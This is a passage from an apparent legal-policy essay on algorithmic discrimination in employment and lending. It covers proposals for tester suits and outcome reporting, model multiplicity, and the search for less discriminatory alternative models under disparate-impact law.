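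Kim and Eisler blame the shortage of successful cases on missing information, caused by the same secrecy that keeps applicants from finding comparators. They would therefore leave the substantive law alone and make gaps between groups visible. They want courts to let testers sue after submitting invented applications, as testers can under housing law. They also want employers, lenders and landlords to report outcomes by protected group, and regulators to have a right to audit the totals.

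The diagnosis is convincing, but it makes algorithms sound simpler than they are. Workday's filings describe a set of tools that behaves differently for each customer, and the Wal-Mart case failed because of this kind of dispersal. Tests of language models have also shown that changing the prompt, for example by adding a paragraph about the company, can make a racial gap appear or vanish. The single practice to examine is therefore one employer's system as that employer set it up. Invented applications show how a program treats the profiles the tester wrote, but only outcome data can show how many real women in the applicant pool have the career breaks the program penalises.

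### Less discriminatory alternatives

Kim and Eisler expect applicants to benefit most at the last stage of a claim. An applicant cannot propose a less discriminatory version of a manager's judgement, but can ask an expert to remove a feature from a model, retrain it on other data and measure the effect. Kim and Eisler cite work by Emily Black and colleagues on model multiplicity, the observation that many models often predict an outcome about equally well. If so, an employer that uses the model with the widest gap between groups needs a reason for not choosing another.

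Andreeva and Matuszyk built two models of car loans, one with gender and one without. The models were about equally accurate, and the one without gender had the narrower gap between men and women.

A developer can search in the same way by training many models, discarding those that predict too poorly, and keeping the one with the smallest gap. But if the developer measures accuracy by agreement with managers' biased ratings, a fairer model will look less accurate, and the developer may discard it.

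The search also requires the developer to know applicants' race or sex when choosing between models, even if the chosen model never uses either. Kim and Eisler acknowledge that correcting a disparity may require a redesign that takes protected groups into account, while the Supreme Court has become increasingly hostile to classification by race. Removing a career-break penalty because it has nothing to do with the work should be safer than adjusting a model until the totals match, since the employer can defend the change without mentioning sex.

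Sargeant and Magnusson add that a less discriminatory algorithm is only one kind of alternative. An employer might also use no algorithm. In the example, recruiters could read the applications of all 400 people who passed the skills test, although it would be harder to check how the recruiters treated career breaks.
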